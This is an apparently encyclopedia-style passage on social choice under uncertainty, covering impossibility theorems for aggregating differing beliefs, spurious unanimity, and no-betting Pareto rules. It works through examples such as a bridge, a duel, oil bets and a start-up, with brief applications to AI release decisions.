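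The group could instead keep the full Pareto principle and stop maximising expected utility. One such rule ranks acts by the average of the members' expected utilities, so *a* scores 0.8 and beats the safe act. This violates *statewise dominance*, the requirement to prefer an act whose outcome is better in every state. If the group judges outcomes by average utility, *a* is worth 0.5 whether or not E occurs, while the safe act is worth 0.6.

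Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, do not think that dominance should always take priority in such conflicts. In one of their examples, a father can pay for three years of university for each of his two children, or for eight years for whichever of them does better in the next test. Each child puts their own chance of doing better at a third, so each expects 8/3, or about 2.7, years from the test and prefers the certain three. But the test would give the family eight years in total instead of six, whoever does better. Many people would still choose three years for each child, as both children prefer.

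Ceron and Vergopoulos propose a compromise in which the group must prefer an act if unanimity and dominance both support it, but need not if only one does. The resulting rule is a weighted mix of the members' expected utilities and the group's own expected utility. In the example with E, if the group calculates its own expected utility from the averages, it chooses *a* when the members' expected utilities together get more than a third of the weight. The group can still violate either principle when the two conflict. They prove that, apart from technical exceptions, a group that always follows one principle must give up the other unless all its members have the same beliefs.

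The rule that averages expected utilities looks more reasonable if the group's utilities can depend on the state. Economists allow this for individuals, since money may matter less to someone if they die than if they live. Averaging the two people's expected utilities values an outcome at 0.4U₁ + 0.1U₂ if E occurs and at 0.1U₁ + 0.4U₂ if it does not. Dominance is no longer a problem, because the group weights person 1's utility four times as heavily as person 2's if E occurs, and the reverse if it does not. A rule of this kind exists for any set of members, and it satisfies even strict Pareto.

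But we can no longer say what the group believes. Its choices fit a probability of 0.5 for E, with utilities of 0.8U₁ + 0.2U₂ if E occurs. They fit a probability of 0.8 equally well if we scale down those utilities and scale up the ones for the other state. Mongin considers this too great a loss, since without definite probabilities "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox".

One can recover definite probabilities by asking people what they would choose if they held a specified belief. Their answers reveal their utilities in each state, and their actual choices then reveal their actual beliefs. However, people may not be able to make sense of the question. Mongin also finds that the impossibility partly returns when the Pareto principle applies to the hypothetical choices as well as the actual ones. If the members' utilities differ enough in every state in a set, the group must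 adopt one member's relative probabilities for those states.

People's preferences may not differ enough in every situation. In good weather, one holidaymaker may care only whether to climb or canoe, and another only whether to picnic or swim, while in bad weather neither cares about any of these choices. The group might then have to follow one person's beliefs about some events and another person's utilities for other events.

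### Incomplete preferences and the 2025 results

A group can also decline to compare some options. The most cautious group ranks one option above another only when every member does. This rule never violates the Pareto principle, but it leaves the group without a view whenever anyone dissents, as in the vote between A, B and C.

A more informative approach gives each member, and the group, a utility function and a set of plausible probabilities. Each considers one act at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in their set. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) reports a theorem that Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon proved for such preferences in 2016. If each member has a pair of outcomes that only they care about, the ex ante Pareto principle requires the group's utility to be a weighted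 sum of the members' utilities, and allows the group to use only probabilities that are plausible to every member with a positive weight.

Suppose that person 1 considers any probability of E from 0.4 to 0.9 plausible, and person 2 any from 0.1 to 0.6. The group can give weight to both people if it uses probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, which both consider plausible. This works because each person now expects somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9 from *a* and no longer clearly prefers it to the safe act, so there is no unanimous choice to respect. If they are instead sure of 0.8 and 0.2, their probabilities don't overlap, and the group must ignore one person even if it leaves many options unranked.

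Kurata and Nakamura add a principle for people who withhold judgment. If no member considers X at least as good as Y, the group should not either. In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives the first politician 30 in state 1 and −70 in state 2, and gives the second the reverse. Both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for state 1. The reform's expected value is 10 for the first politician if that probability is 0.8, and 10 for the second if it is 0.2, so neither considers the status quo at least as good. Under this principle, the group cannot consider it at least as good either, although the two politicians' payoffs from the reform average −20 in each state.

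This principle provably leads to dictatorship over utilities even when all members have the same set of plausible probabilities, unless that set contains only one probability distribution. A group that wants to respect its members' hesitations as well as their preferences is therefore worse off than one that ignores the hesitations.

Sets of plausible probabilities are crude, because a probability is either in the set or out of it. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, a paper from 2025 in its revised version, allows for degrees. Each person assigns every probability distribution *p* a number c(p), which is zero for the distributions they find most plausible and higher for less plausible ones. They consider act *f* at least as good as act *g* if

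EUₚ(f) + c(p) ≥ EUₚ(g)

for every *p*, where EUₚ is expected utility calculated with *p*. A less plausible distribution can therefore count against *f* only if it favours *g* by a wide enough margin. Preferences of this kind can be incomplete and even intransitive, so the theorem asks much less of the group's rationality than Mongin's does.

Nakamura again assumes that each member has a pair of outcomes that only they care about. The ex ante Pareto principle then implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and that

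c₀(p) ≥ wᵢcᵢ(p)

for every member *i* and every distribution *p*, where c₀ belongs to the group. The group must find at least one distribution most plausible, and there c₀ is zero. Every member with a positive weight must then have a cᵢ of zero at the same distribution. So the group has to ignore somebody unless there is a single distribution that all its members find most plausible.

Close or overlapping beliefs do not prevent dictatorship. Suppose two principals with different values have best guesses of 4% and 5% for the chance that a system fails, and each finds the other's guess almost as plausible as their own. A group that respects all their unanimous preferences must still give one principal no weight.

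## Unanimous agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

The impossibility theorems for groups with differing beliefs assume that a group must respect every preference its members share. Mongin argues that some shared preferences do not deserve this respect. He calls it *spurious unanimity* whenever people agree on a preference but not on their reasons for it. He wrote the argument in 1997 but did not publish it in a journal until 2016. Later writers mostly use the term more narrowly, for cases where people agree on a choice only because their differences in belief offset their differences in value.

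### A bridge and a duel

Mongin imagines a bridge between two countries, L and T. L is poor but peaceful, with old crafts and farming that does little harm to the environment. T has grown rich quickly at the expense of its own traditions and environment. Some people in L expect the bridge to bring in so many goods, people and techniques from T that the old way of life will disappear, and they would welcome this. The others expect T's businesses to take no interest in such a small country, so they think the bridge will make life slightly more convenient and change little else, which is what they want. An international organisation will pay for the bridge as soon as the people of L agree to it, and they all do.

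Each group's support depends on a forecast that the other group rejects. The traditionalists would oppose the bridge if they believed the modernisers' forecast, and the modernisers would lose their main reason for wanting it if they believed the traditionalists' forecast. Mongin concludes that the organisation should not treat the agreement as a case for funding the bridge.

Gilboa and colleagues, in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use a duel instead. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight at dawn, and either can back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A man who gives himself a probability *p* of winning expects

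p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5

so he fights only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. If each man puts his own chance at 85%, each expects to gain 0.1 and both turn up.

No single belief could make both men willing, because their chances of winning must add up to 1. If they agreed on any figure between 1/6 and 5/6 for the first man's chance, both would stay at home. At even odds, each would expect to lose 2. Yet the ex ante Pareto principle requires society to prefer the duel, since both men do. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, but they do not argue that society should stop it.

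### Mongin's argument, premise by premise

The argument is about an observer, such as the funding organisation, who has to rank options for a group. It has three premises:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. The individuals' preferences, taken by themselves, are not such a reason.
3. The observer may draw reasons only from the individuals' preferences and from their reasons for those preferences.

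By the second premise, the shared preference for the bridge is not enough, so the observer must also consider people's reasons for it. The modernisers want the bridge because they think the old way of life will probably disappear, and the traditionalists want it because they think the old way of life will probably survive. The observer cannot accept both reasons, and the third premise provides no way to choose between them. The agreement therefore does not commit the observer to supporting or opposing the bridge. An observer who sides with one group may still favour the bridge, but because of that group's reasons rather than the unanimity. The argument does not require the observer to maximise expected utility, so it does not depend on the impossibility theorems.

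The first premise suits a body that must defend its choices, such as a court. It is less obviously right for an official who only registers a contract. Nehring (2005) observes in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* that economists usually think it is enough for people to agree on an outcome, whatever their reasons, while reasons matter much more in law and politics. He suggests that a unanimous group may not need reasons, since there is "no need for legitimation without contestation".

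To support the second premise, Mongin points out that somebody who prefers reading to gymnastics may still have good reason to exercise, and that this would be true even if everyone shared that taste. People may also want a bridge without having considered how it will redirect trade. But he calls tastes "one consideration to be balanced against others", which makes them reasons, if weak ones. The shared preference could then decide the matter when the reasons behind it conflict, and the observer would have to favour the bridge after all. Mongin needs the stronger claim that a preference has no weight apart from the reasons behind it. This is plausible for the bridge, which nobody in L wants for its own sake, but less so where people care about making the choice themselves.

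The third premise is meant to stop observers from imposing their own opinions, but real observers usually know more than it allows. The funding organisation could study what happened to other small countries after a bridge opened, and might learn which forecast is better. This would break the deadlock, but the agreement itself would still not be a good reason to build the bridge. If the organisation found that the modernisers were right, it would know that the traditionalists supported the bridge because of a mistaken forecast.

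Whether the two groups' reasons conflict depends on how one describes them. Both groups could say that the bridge will probably bring what they want, and at that level they agree. Mongin accepts that some other account of their reasons might make the agreement genuine. But he replies that in expected utility theory the only kinds of reason are the probabilities of events and the utilities of outcomes, and the groups disagree about both.

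He also extends the argument to choices without uncertainty. Suppose everybody knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. "Cynics" want the old way of life to end but don't want the poor to be more comfortable, because they expect the poor would then demand more political power. "Sentimentalists" have the opposite preferences. Both groups support the bridge because each thinks the good outweighs the bad, but Mongin considers this agreement spurious too.

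Many economists think that goes too far, because ordinary trade and political compromise often have the same form. Gilboa and colleagues, in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, object only to agreement that rests on incompatible beliefs, which suggest that somebody is mistaken. They accept trade between people with different tastes because tastes cannot be wrong. On this view, the cynics and sentimentalists can have their bridge because both groups will get what they expect, whereas at least one group in the original example will not.

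### Why differing probabilities always produce such cases

Mongin's general construction extends the earlier example in which two people choose act *a* for opposite reasons. Act *a* yields outcome *c* if event E occurs and *d* otherwise, and act *b* does the reverse. Person 1 prefers *c* and thinks E more likely than not, while person 2 prefers *d* and thinks E less likely than not. For each person *i*,

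EUᵢ(a) − EUᵢ(b) = [2Pᵢ(E) − 1] × [Uᵢ(c) − Uᵢ(d)]

Both brackets are positive for person 1 and both are negative for person 2, so the product is positive for each person and they agree that *a* is better.

The construction needs an event that one person puts above 50% and the other puts below it. In Savage's framework, such an event can be constructed whenever the two people's probabilities differ. When both probabilities are below 50%, as with the failure estimates of 2% and 10%, adding a lottery makes the event more likely. When both are above 50%, requiring a lottery win as well makes it less likely. For example, two people who give an event 60% and 70% will give about 46% and 54% to that event occurring together with a win in a lottery with a 77% chance of winning. However, many acts built in this way are artificial, and the construction does not show how often a real group's options take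 this form.

Mongin suspected that other theories of choice would have the same problem if they treated beliefs and desires as independent reasons for action. Kurata and Nakamura find it even in their example of two politicians who share a range of plausible probabilities. Both politicians decline to call the status quo at least as good as the reform, one because of the top of the range and the other because of the bottom.

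### Consent and the charge of paternalism

A defender of the duel can reply that both men are adults who have accepted the danger, and that nobody else will be hurt. Stopping them because their beliefs conflict would be paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good.

Mongin's argument leaves some room for this reply because he distinguishes preferring from deciding. Voters may unanimously elect a candidate, perhaps for strategic reasons, even though many of them prefer a rival. Democratic principles still make the result legitimate. Likewise, if the people of L voted for the bridge, the vote itself would have authority. Mongin thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democratic decisions too, but not one that undermines democracy. People can therefore have a right to choose an option even if their agreement does not show that it is better.

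Nehring explains the charge of paternalism with an example of two investors who would split a project's profits equally. The project returns ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise, so it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%. The first investor gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the second gives them 10% and 90%. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9% and declines. Averaging their estimates gives each event a probability of 50% and the project a 25% chance of success, which favours investing. The investors want the same thing and disagree only about facts. They already know each other's estimates, so an adviser who tells them to act on the 25% offers no new information and is in effect telling both that their beliefs are wrong.

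Nehring describes two ways to defend their refusal. A pluralist denies that rational people must share a prior, so the disagreement is no evidence that either investor has reasoned badly. A liberal may accept that at least one of them has made a mistake, but holds that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs. Only the pluralist defence depends on the case against common priors, but the liberal defence supports the investors' right to choose without showing that their choice is wise.

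Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, holds that the ex ante Pareto principle expresses an ideal of autonomy, that of deferring to people's own attitudes to risk. In his example, one medicine will fully cure one of two patients and do nothing for the other, and each has an even chance of being cured. Another medicine is certain to partially cure both. If both patients like taking risks and prefer the first medicine, Cibinel thinks we should not give them the second.

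But Cibinel limits the argument to people who have the same evidence and probabilities as each other and as whoever makes the decision. He acknowledges that false beliefs, or beliefs based on much less evidence, might justify overriding a unanimous preference. He defends letting people decide how much danger to accept, but not how much danger there is. For example, his argument covers a duellist's willingness to risk death for honour but not the duellist's 85% estimate of his own chances.

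*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) gives a reason to discount agreement even when everyone shares the same probabilities. Two children, Adam and Bill, are going blind. One medicine would leave both considerably impaired, with a utility of 0.8 each. The other would give one child perfect sight, with a utility of 1, and leave the other severely impaired, with a utility of 0.65. Each child is equally likely to be the one who gets perfect sight. The second medicine therefore has an expected utility of 0.825 for each child, so a guardian acting for either child would choose it. But if the guardians knew the outcome in advance, the guardian of the child who would end up severely impaired would object.

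The person choosing the medicine cares especially about whoever ends up worse off, and would pick the first medicine if she knew which child would lose from the second. She would make that choice whichever child it was, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should pick the first medicine now. The same reasoning counts against the duel if an observer can compare the men's utilities and gives both equal weight. Whoever wins, the total will be 1 − 5 = −4, compared with 0 for no duel. However, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve made their patients children to set autonomy aside. The duellists are adults, so their consent still has to be weighed against the expected loss.

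Financial regulators face a similar question. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, imagines two investors who both know that they are trading only because their beliefs differ. He asks when, if ever, society should try to prevent such trades if they cost nobody else anything. Drawing a consistent line may also be difficult. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* considers a regulator that meets these conditions:

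- It never objects to a trade between people with identical beliefs.
- If it allows several unrelated trades of this kind, it allows them all together.
- If it allows two unrelated trades together, it allows each of them alone.

Permitting every trade is the only policy that meets all three, so a regulator that wants to stop some bets must give up at least one of the three.

### When the choice binds other people

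Consent carries less weight when others have to live with the result. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, describe the duel as a transaction between individuals and the bridge as a public good. A duellist can withdraw before the duel, but nobody in L can opt out of the bridge once it is built, and the next generation will have had no say in it.

Nehring tests how much this matters by turning his two investors into trustees who manage money for an under-age heir. The liberal defence no longer works, because trustees have no right to make mistakes with somebody else's money. He thinks the pluralist defence fails too. The trustees need a probability for their joint decision, and they can adopt 25% as a summary of their combined judgement without conceding that either should believe it. They might then be right to invest, although each would decline alone.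 Nehring admits this is close to a paradox. The result also depends on averaging their estimates for the two events separately. Averaging their estimates for the whole project would leave the chance of success at 9%.

Principals who share an AI system are often in the trustees' position. Two companies that bet their own money on a test result may need no justification beyond their consent. But if they agree to release a system because each expects a different result, the people it affects have not accepted either forecast, so the companies still need a defensible estimate of the risk.

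### Agreement on probabilities can mislead too

Mongin's urn example shows that it is not safe to trust people just because they agree on the probabilities. Suppose that one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer knows the setup but sees neither ball. Let E be the event that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two).

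E occurs if the two balls are the same color. Someone who has drawn a black ball gives E a 90% chance, because the other ball is probably black too. Someone who has drawn a white ball gives E only a 10% chance, because the other ball is unlikely to be white. If both people separately tell the observer that E is improbable, both must have drawn white balls, so E is certain. An observer who averaged the two reports would give E a 10% chance.

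Safety assessments can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a system fails only if both of its components are faulty, and each has an independent 5% chance of being faulty. A inspects one component, B inspects the other, and both find a fault. Each privately reports a 5% risk of failure, because each still gives the other component a 5% chance of being faulty. The reports agree and look reassuring, but the system is certain to fail. If either component had been sound, its inspector would have reported a risk of zero.

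In the urn example, the problem disappears if the two people hear each other's reports. Each can then work out that the other has drawn a white ball, so both become certain of E, and the observer can safely agree. Other cases may need more rounds of reporting. Mongin conjectures that, for any fixed number of rounds, there is a case where agreement would still mislead the observer. The observer could safely rely on the estimates only if they were common knowledge, as in Aumann's theorem.

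The example also applies to choices. Before they talk, both people would rather bet on an odd number of white balls than on an even number, but the observer should prefer to bet on an even number. The two people have the same probabilities and can have the same utilities, so their agreement does not rest on any conflict between them. Unanimity rules that exclude only agreements based on conflicting beliefs would therefore still endorse the wrong bet.

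Mongin and Pivato call this problem *complementary ignorance*, and illustrate it with a card from a shuffled deck. The card has a 49% chance of being red, a 49% chance of being black and a 2% chance of being the joker. Alice privately learns that it is not black, and Bob privately learns that it is not red. Each now gives the joker about a 4% chance, and both prefer to bet against it. But their combined information proves that the card is the joker. Their shared 4% estimate does not reveal this, but *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) points out that an observer could discover it from their full beliefs, because Alice gives black no chance and Bob gives red none.

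These examples all depend on private information. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) notes that differences in belief can have other causes, and people who have seen only the same public evidence have no private information to combine. An observer may still doubt their competence. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) discusses a gamble that gains 1 in either of two good states and loses 2 in a bad one, so it is worth taking if the bad state has a probability below one third. A decision-maker who thinks all the experts are too optimistic may give the bad state a higher probability than any of them does, and so refuse a gamble they unanimously recommend.

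## Weaker unanimity rules that discount bets

A group that avoids dictatorship by giving up the ex ante Pareto principle entirely may overrule its members even when their agreement is sound. Economists have therefore proposed rules that respect some unanimous choices but give no weight to bets. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, by Gilboa and colleagues, uses two examples to show which unanimous choices such a rule must distinguish.

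Ann and Bill have a dollar each and do not mind risk. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel a year from now, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. They agree that Ann will take both dollars if the price is above $100 and that Bill will take them otherwise. Each expects to end up with 2/3 × $2, or about $1.33, on average, so both prefer the bet to keeping their dollar.

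Agnes has an idea for a start-up that needs $1 million. It will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but will not risk her own savings. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund and does not mind risk, thinks the chance is 30%. He offers the $1 million in return for half the profit. Success would bring each of them $4.5 million, and failure would cost Barry $1 million and Agnes nothing. Barry expects to gain 0.3 × 4.5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.65 million, so both want the deal.

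Gilboa and colleagues object only to the oil bet, although the parties' beliefs differ in both cases. In the standard theory of trade, the oil bet is indistinguishable from barter. Suppose two people each have an apple and a banana, and one values apples twice as much as bananas while the other values bananas twice as much as apples. They will swap until one has both apples and the other has both bananas. The equations are the same as for Ann and Bill, but Ann's and Bill's probabilities cannot both be right.

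### Respecting agreement only where probabilities are shared

The *restricted Pareto condition* in Gilboa and colleagues' *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* covers only acts that they call lotteries. An act is a lottery if everyone gives the same probability to each event that affects its outcome. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too.

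Suppose that the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and that events can be divided as finely as one likes. The condition then holds exactly when

P₀(E) = v₁P₁(E) + … + vₙPₙ(E)

for every event E, where P₀ is the group's probability and the weights add up to 1, and the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The condition applies only where people agree on the probabilities, yet it determines the form of the group's beliefs about everything else.

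The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem, since everyone accepts the odds of a lottery. The proof for beliefs starts with an event that every member considers 50% likely and two outcomes that the group does not value equally. One act yields the better outcome if the event occurs and the worse one if it does not, and another act does the reverse. Every member is indifferent between these acts, so the group must be too, which means it also considers the event 50% likely.

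Now suppose that one member gives 30% to each of two events, E and F, another gives 60% to each, and the group gives E 40% and F 44%. A theorem of Aleksei Lyapunov guarantees that there is an event whose probability, for each member and for the group, is the average of their probabilities for E and for not F. Both members consider this event 50% likely, since (30 + 70)/2 and (60 + 40)/2 are both 50. The group gives it (40 + 56)/2, or 48%, which contradicts the previous step. The group must therefore give E and F the same probability. More generally, its probability for any event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. A similar averaging argument shows that this dependence is linear, so the group's probability is a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. The weights add up to 1 because everyone gives 100% to an event that is certain to happen.

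The theorem allows weights that are zero or negative, so ruling out a dictator requires further conditions. If all the weights are positive, the group will accept the start-up, because Agnes and Barry both gain at any probability of success between 30% and 90%. The group will favour the oil bet only if its beliefs and its utility weights lean towards the same person. If a dollar counts equally whoever has it, the group is indifferent, because the bet only transfers money between people.

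The condition requires everyone's probabilities, and it can lead to error when people have private information. Pivato and Tchouante point out that the events it applies to also change as people learn more and their agreements change. They also argue that a single theorem should not settle both what a group should believe and how it should weigh its members' interests, because the first is a question about knowledge and the second is a question of ethics.

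Their own rule uses *almost-objective* events. Suppose we could measure the oil price to any number of decimal places. Ann and Bill disagree about whether it will exceed $100, but both will assign a probability of nearly 10% to its fifth decimal digit being 7, unless their beliefs are very jagged. The further along the digit is, the closer both probabilities come to 10%. Henri Poincaré used this idea to explain why people can reasonably assign odds to a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it produces its results.

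Pivato and Tchouante consider sequences of acts that depend on such events. Their condition is that if every member eventually prefers one sequence to another by a definite margin, the group must not eventually prefer the other. The group meets this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities with no negative weights. The condition doesn't restrict the group's beliefs, and applying it requires knowing only that the members' beliefs belong to some broad family, such as those with smooth probability curves. But the group still needs a probability from another source before it can decide whether to back Agnes.

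### A single belief that would justify the deal

Restricted Pareto makes no use of the fact that Agnes and Barry agree on the deal, since their probabilities differ. *No-betting Pareto dominance* does. A party is *involved* in a choice between acts *f* and *g* if it values their outcomes differently in at least one state. Act *f* no-betting Pareto dominates *g* if:

1. Every involved party strictly prefers *f* by its own belief.
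2. There is a single probability distribution *p* for which Σₛ p(s)Uᵢ(f(s)) > Σₛ p(s)Uᵢ(g(s)) for every involved party *i*.

Nobody has to hold the belief *p*. Barry gains from the start-up if its chance of success is above 1/5.5, or about 18%, and Agnes gains if it is above zero. A shared belief of 50% would justify the deal for both, so it passes. Ann gains from the oil bet only if expensive oil is more than 50% likely, and Bill only if it is less than 50% likely, so the bet fails. The duel fails for the same reason.

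Gilboa and colleagues prove that the second condition holds exactly when, for every way of weighting the involved parties' utilities, the weighted sum is higher under *f* in at least one state, so one can check it without searching for a probability. Ann and Bill have $2 between them in both states with or without the bet, so with equal weights the bet doesn't raise the sum in either state. Agnes and Barry both gain if the start-up succeeds, so the sum is higher in that state under any weights.

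They also prove that a pure bet never passes. In a pure bet, everyone starts with a riskless amount of money and the deal only redistributes it. People who are risk-averse or risk-neutral give up a riskless amount only for a positive expected gain. Under any shared belief, the expected gains add up to at most zero, so they cannot all be positive.

Trades that reduce risk can satisfy the second condition. Suppose that two people who dislike risk equally have a fixed total between them, but one is richer if it rains and the other if it is dry. A trade satisfies the condition if it narrows the gap between wet and dry for both people, and fails if it widens the gap for both. Gilboa and colleagues show that whenever people accept a money trade that fails the condition, a bookmaker could exploit the difference in their beliefs. Knowing only that they accepted the trade, the bookmaker could design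 a bet that some of them would take even if they had no risks to share, and could charge a fee for arranging it.

A regulator applying this test would need to know the parties' utilities but not their beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues imagine pension funds and banks having to name one belief under which a proposed trade benefits them all. The regulator would set the degree of risk aversion suitable for each kind of institution. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) shows that a computer can quickly check whether such a belief exists.

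The rule has a weakness when several deals follow one another. Gayer and colleagues prove that two deals can each pass even though their combined effect fails. The oil bet can be split up in this way:

| | Ann: high price / low price | Bill: high price / low price | Shared beliefs in a high price that justify the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 / $1 | $1 / $1 | |
| After step 1 | $1.70 / $0 | $1.10 / $1.10 | Above 59% |
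| After step 2 | $2 / $0 | $0 / $2 | Below 45% |

Ann and Bill each want both steps by their own beliefs, and each step has a shared belief that justifies it, but together the steps produce the original bet. This is possible only because somebody else adds money in one state and takes it away in the other. Gayer and colleagues prove that if every step only moves money between the parties, no series of approved steps can add up to a bet.

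### Whether the shared belief must lie between the parties' own

No-betting Pareto allows a deal to be justified by a belief that all the parties reject. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of Amy and Bruce, who are considering a deal with three possible states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy's gain from the deal | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bruce's gain from the deal | −1 | +1 | 0 |
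| Amy's belief | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Bruce's belief | 30% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

Amy accepts because she thinks state 1 is more likely than state 3, and Bruce accepts because he thinks state 2 is more likely than state 1. A shared belief can justify the deal only if, under it, state 2 is more likely than state 1 and state 1 is more likely than state 3. But Amy and Bruce both think state 3 is at least as likely as state 2, so no weighted average of their beliefs can justify the deal. Gilboa and colleagues would still allow it, arguing that if the parties disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and they may all be.

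This freedom creates a loophole. Suppose two investors are each certain of a different state, and the deal pays only one investor in each state. No mixture of their beliefs can justify it. Now add a third state, which both consider impossible, where the deal brings everybody eternal bliss. A shared belief that gives this state some weight will justify the deal. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and respond that one must define the states carefully. This would be hard for a policy on advanced AI, because its supporters can easily describe a future in which everybody benefits enormously.

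Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, closes the loophole by requiring the justifying belief to match the parties' probabilities wherever they agree. In Qu's example, Alice and Bob are considering a bet about the filling of a $90 pillow. Both think there is a 10% chance that it is goose down, which would make the pillow a limited edition and earn each of them $30 after costs. If it is not goose down, they will have to cut the pillow open. Alice then loses $100 and Bob wins $10 if it contains feathers, while Alice wins $10 and Bob loses $100 if it contains polyester. Alice thinks polyester is 80% likely and Bob thinks feathers are 80% likely, so each expects to gain $1.

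The bet passes the no-betting test because a 70% chance of goose down would make it worthwhile for both. At the agreed 10% chance, their expected gains add up to 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 90 = −$75, so at least one of them must lose. Qu argues that the justification for interfering with people's choices is that their beliefs conflict, so there is no reason to set aside a probability they share. Amy and Bruce's deal still passes Qu's test, because they agree only on which of two states is likelier, not on the probability of any state.

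Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter rule, *unanimity Pareto dominance*, under which every involved party must gain according to every party's belief:

Σₛ pₖ(s)Uᵢ(f(s)) > Σₛ pₖ(s)Uᵢ(g(s)) for all *i* and *k*

They describe it as a test of good faith. If Ann trusts her own estimate, she must think Bill is making a mistake and that she is taking advantage of it. The start-up passes because it raises expected utility for both Agnes and Barry whether the probability of success is 30% or 90%. The same holds for any probability in between, because expected utility changes linearly with the probabilities. Any combination of approved deals is also approved.

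The two rules give different results in a variant of the start-up example. Suppose that Ada must work 16 hours a day for three years to receive her half of the profit, and that she values this sacrifice at $2 million. She puts the chance of success at 90%, so she expects to gain 0.9 × 4.5 − 2 = $2.05 million. Her investor, Babbage, puts it at 30%, so he expects her to lose $0.65 million. The no-betting test allows the deal because both would gain if the chance of success were 90%. Unanimity Pareto does not, because Babbage expects to profit while Ada loses.

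### Ranking no bet above a bet

The oil bet can fail the tests for particular deals, but those tests cannot rank keeping the dollars above the bet. To rank higher, keeping the dollars would have to be better for Ann and Bill by their own beliefs, and both want the bet.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, drop that requirement. They assume a planner who knows that some of the parties' beliefs are distorted but not whose. The planner treats every weighted average of the parties' beliefs as reasonable, and looks for conclusions that hold under all of them. With utility weights λᵢ, option *x* is *belief-neutral superior* to *y* if

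Σᵢ λᵢ Eₕ[Uᵢ(x)] ≥ Σᵢ λᵢ Eₕ[Uᵢ(y)]

for every reasonable belief *h*, with a strict inequality for at least one.

They illustrate this with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, also about a pillow. Joe was 90% sure that the filling was natural, and Bob was 90% sure that it was not. To find out, they had to cut the pillow open. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 on a new pillow. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35. If a dollar counts equally for both, the $100 cancels out and the bet costs them $50 in total under any belief.

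A second version of the criterion does not need fixed utility weights. An option is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under each reasonable belief, some feasible alternative would benefit at least one party and harm nobody. The alternative can differ from belief to belief. By Joe's belief, the bet is worth $35 to him and −$85 to Bob, so both would do better if Bob gave him $80 and they left the pillow alone. By Bob's belief, both would do better if Joe gave Bob money instead.

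The criterion ranks Ann and Bill's bet equal to no bet if they do not mind risk and their dollars count equally, because the bet only moves money between them. If both dislike risk equally, it ranks no bet above the bet, because $2 for one and nothing for the other is worth less in total than $1 each, whatever the oil price turns out to be. It ranks the start-up above no deal because both parties gain under every belief between 30% and 90%.

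The criterion often gives no ranking. If Bob instead believes that the pillow is poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to society, the bet is worthwhile under his belief but wasteful under Joe's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such cases.

They can narrow the set of reasonable beliefs when the parties agree on overall statistics. In their example, all motorists know the average accident rate, but each thinks accidents happen to other people and so does not wear a seat belt. Every reasonable belief must match the known average, so the planner can judge a seat-belt law without deciding which drivers are overconfident. A similar argument could apply to AI developers who agree on an industry-wide failure rate but each consider their own systems an exception.

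### Parties with ranges of beliefs

In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) consider parties who each find a range of probabilities plausible and clearly prefer one act to another only if it does better at every probability in their range. In their example, the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under a climate policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. To give weight to both governments and respect every clear preference they share, the European Commission must use only probabilities in the overlap, from 40% to 50%. If the French range were 10% to 30%, there would be no overlap, and the Commission could not do both.

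Their *common-taste* rule respects a shared clear preference between two acts only if everyone values the possible outcomes alike, apart from the choice of unit and zero. For example, if both acts can lead only to one outcome that everyone likes or one that everyone dislikes, a shared preference means that everyone thinks the same act is more likely to produce the good outcome. The agreement cannot result from opposing values offsetting conflicting beliefs. Danan and colleagues prove that a group follows this rule exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and each of its probability distributions is a weighted average of ones that members find plausible. Under this rule, the Commission could use any probabilities between 10% and 60%, even with the narrower French range.

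The common-taste rule does not directly cover the start-up, because failure would cost Barry money and leave Agnes unaffected. But Danan and colleagues show that any group that follows the rule must also respect unanimity Pareto, so it must accept the deal. The belief-neutral criterion is the special case where each member has a single belief and the group keeps every mixture of those beliefs.

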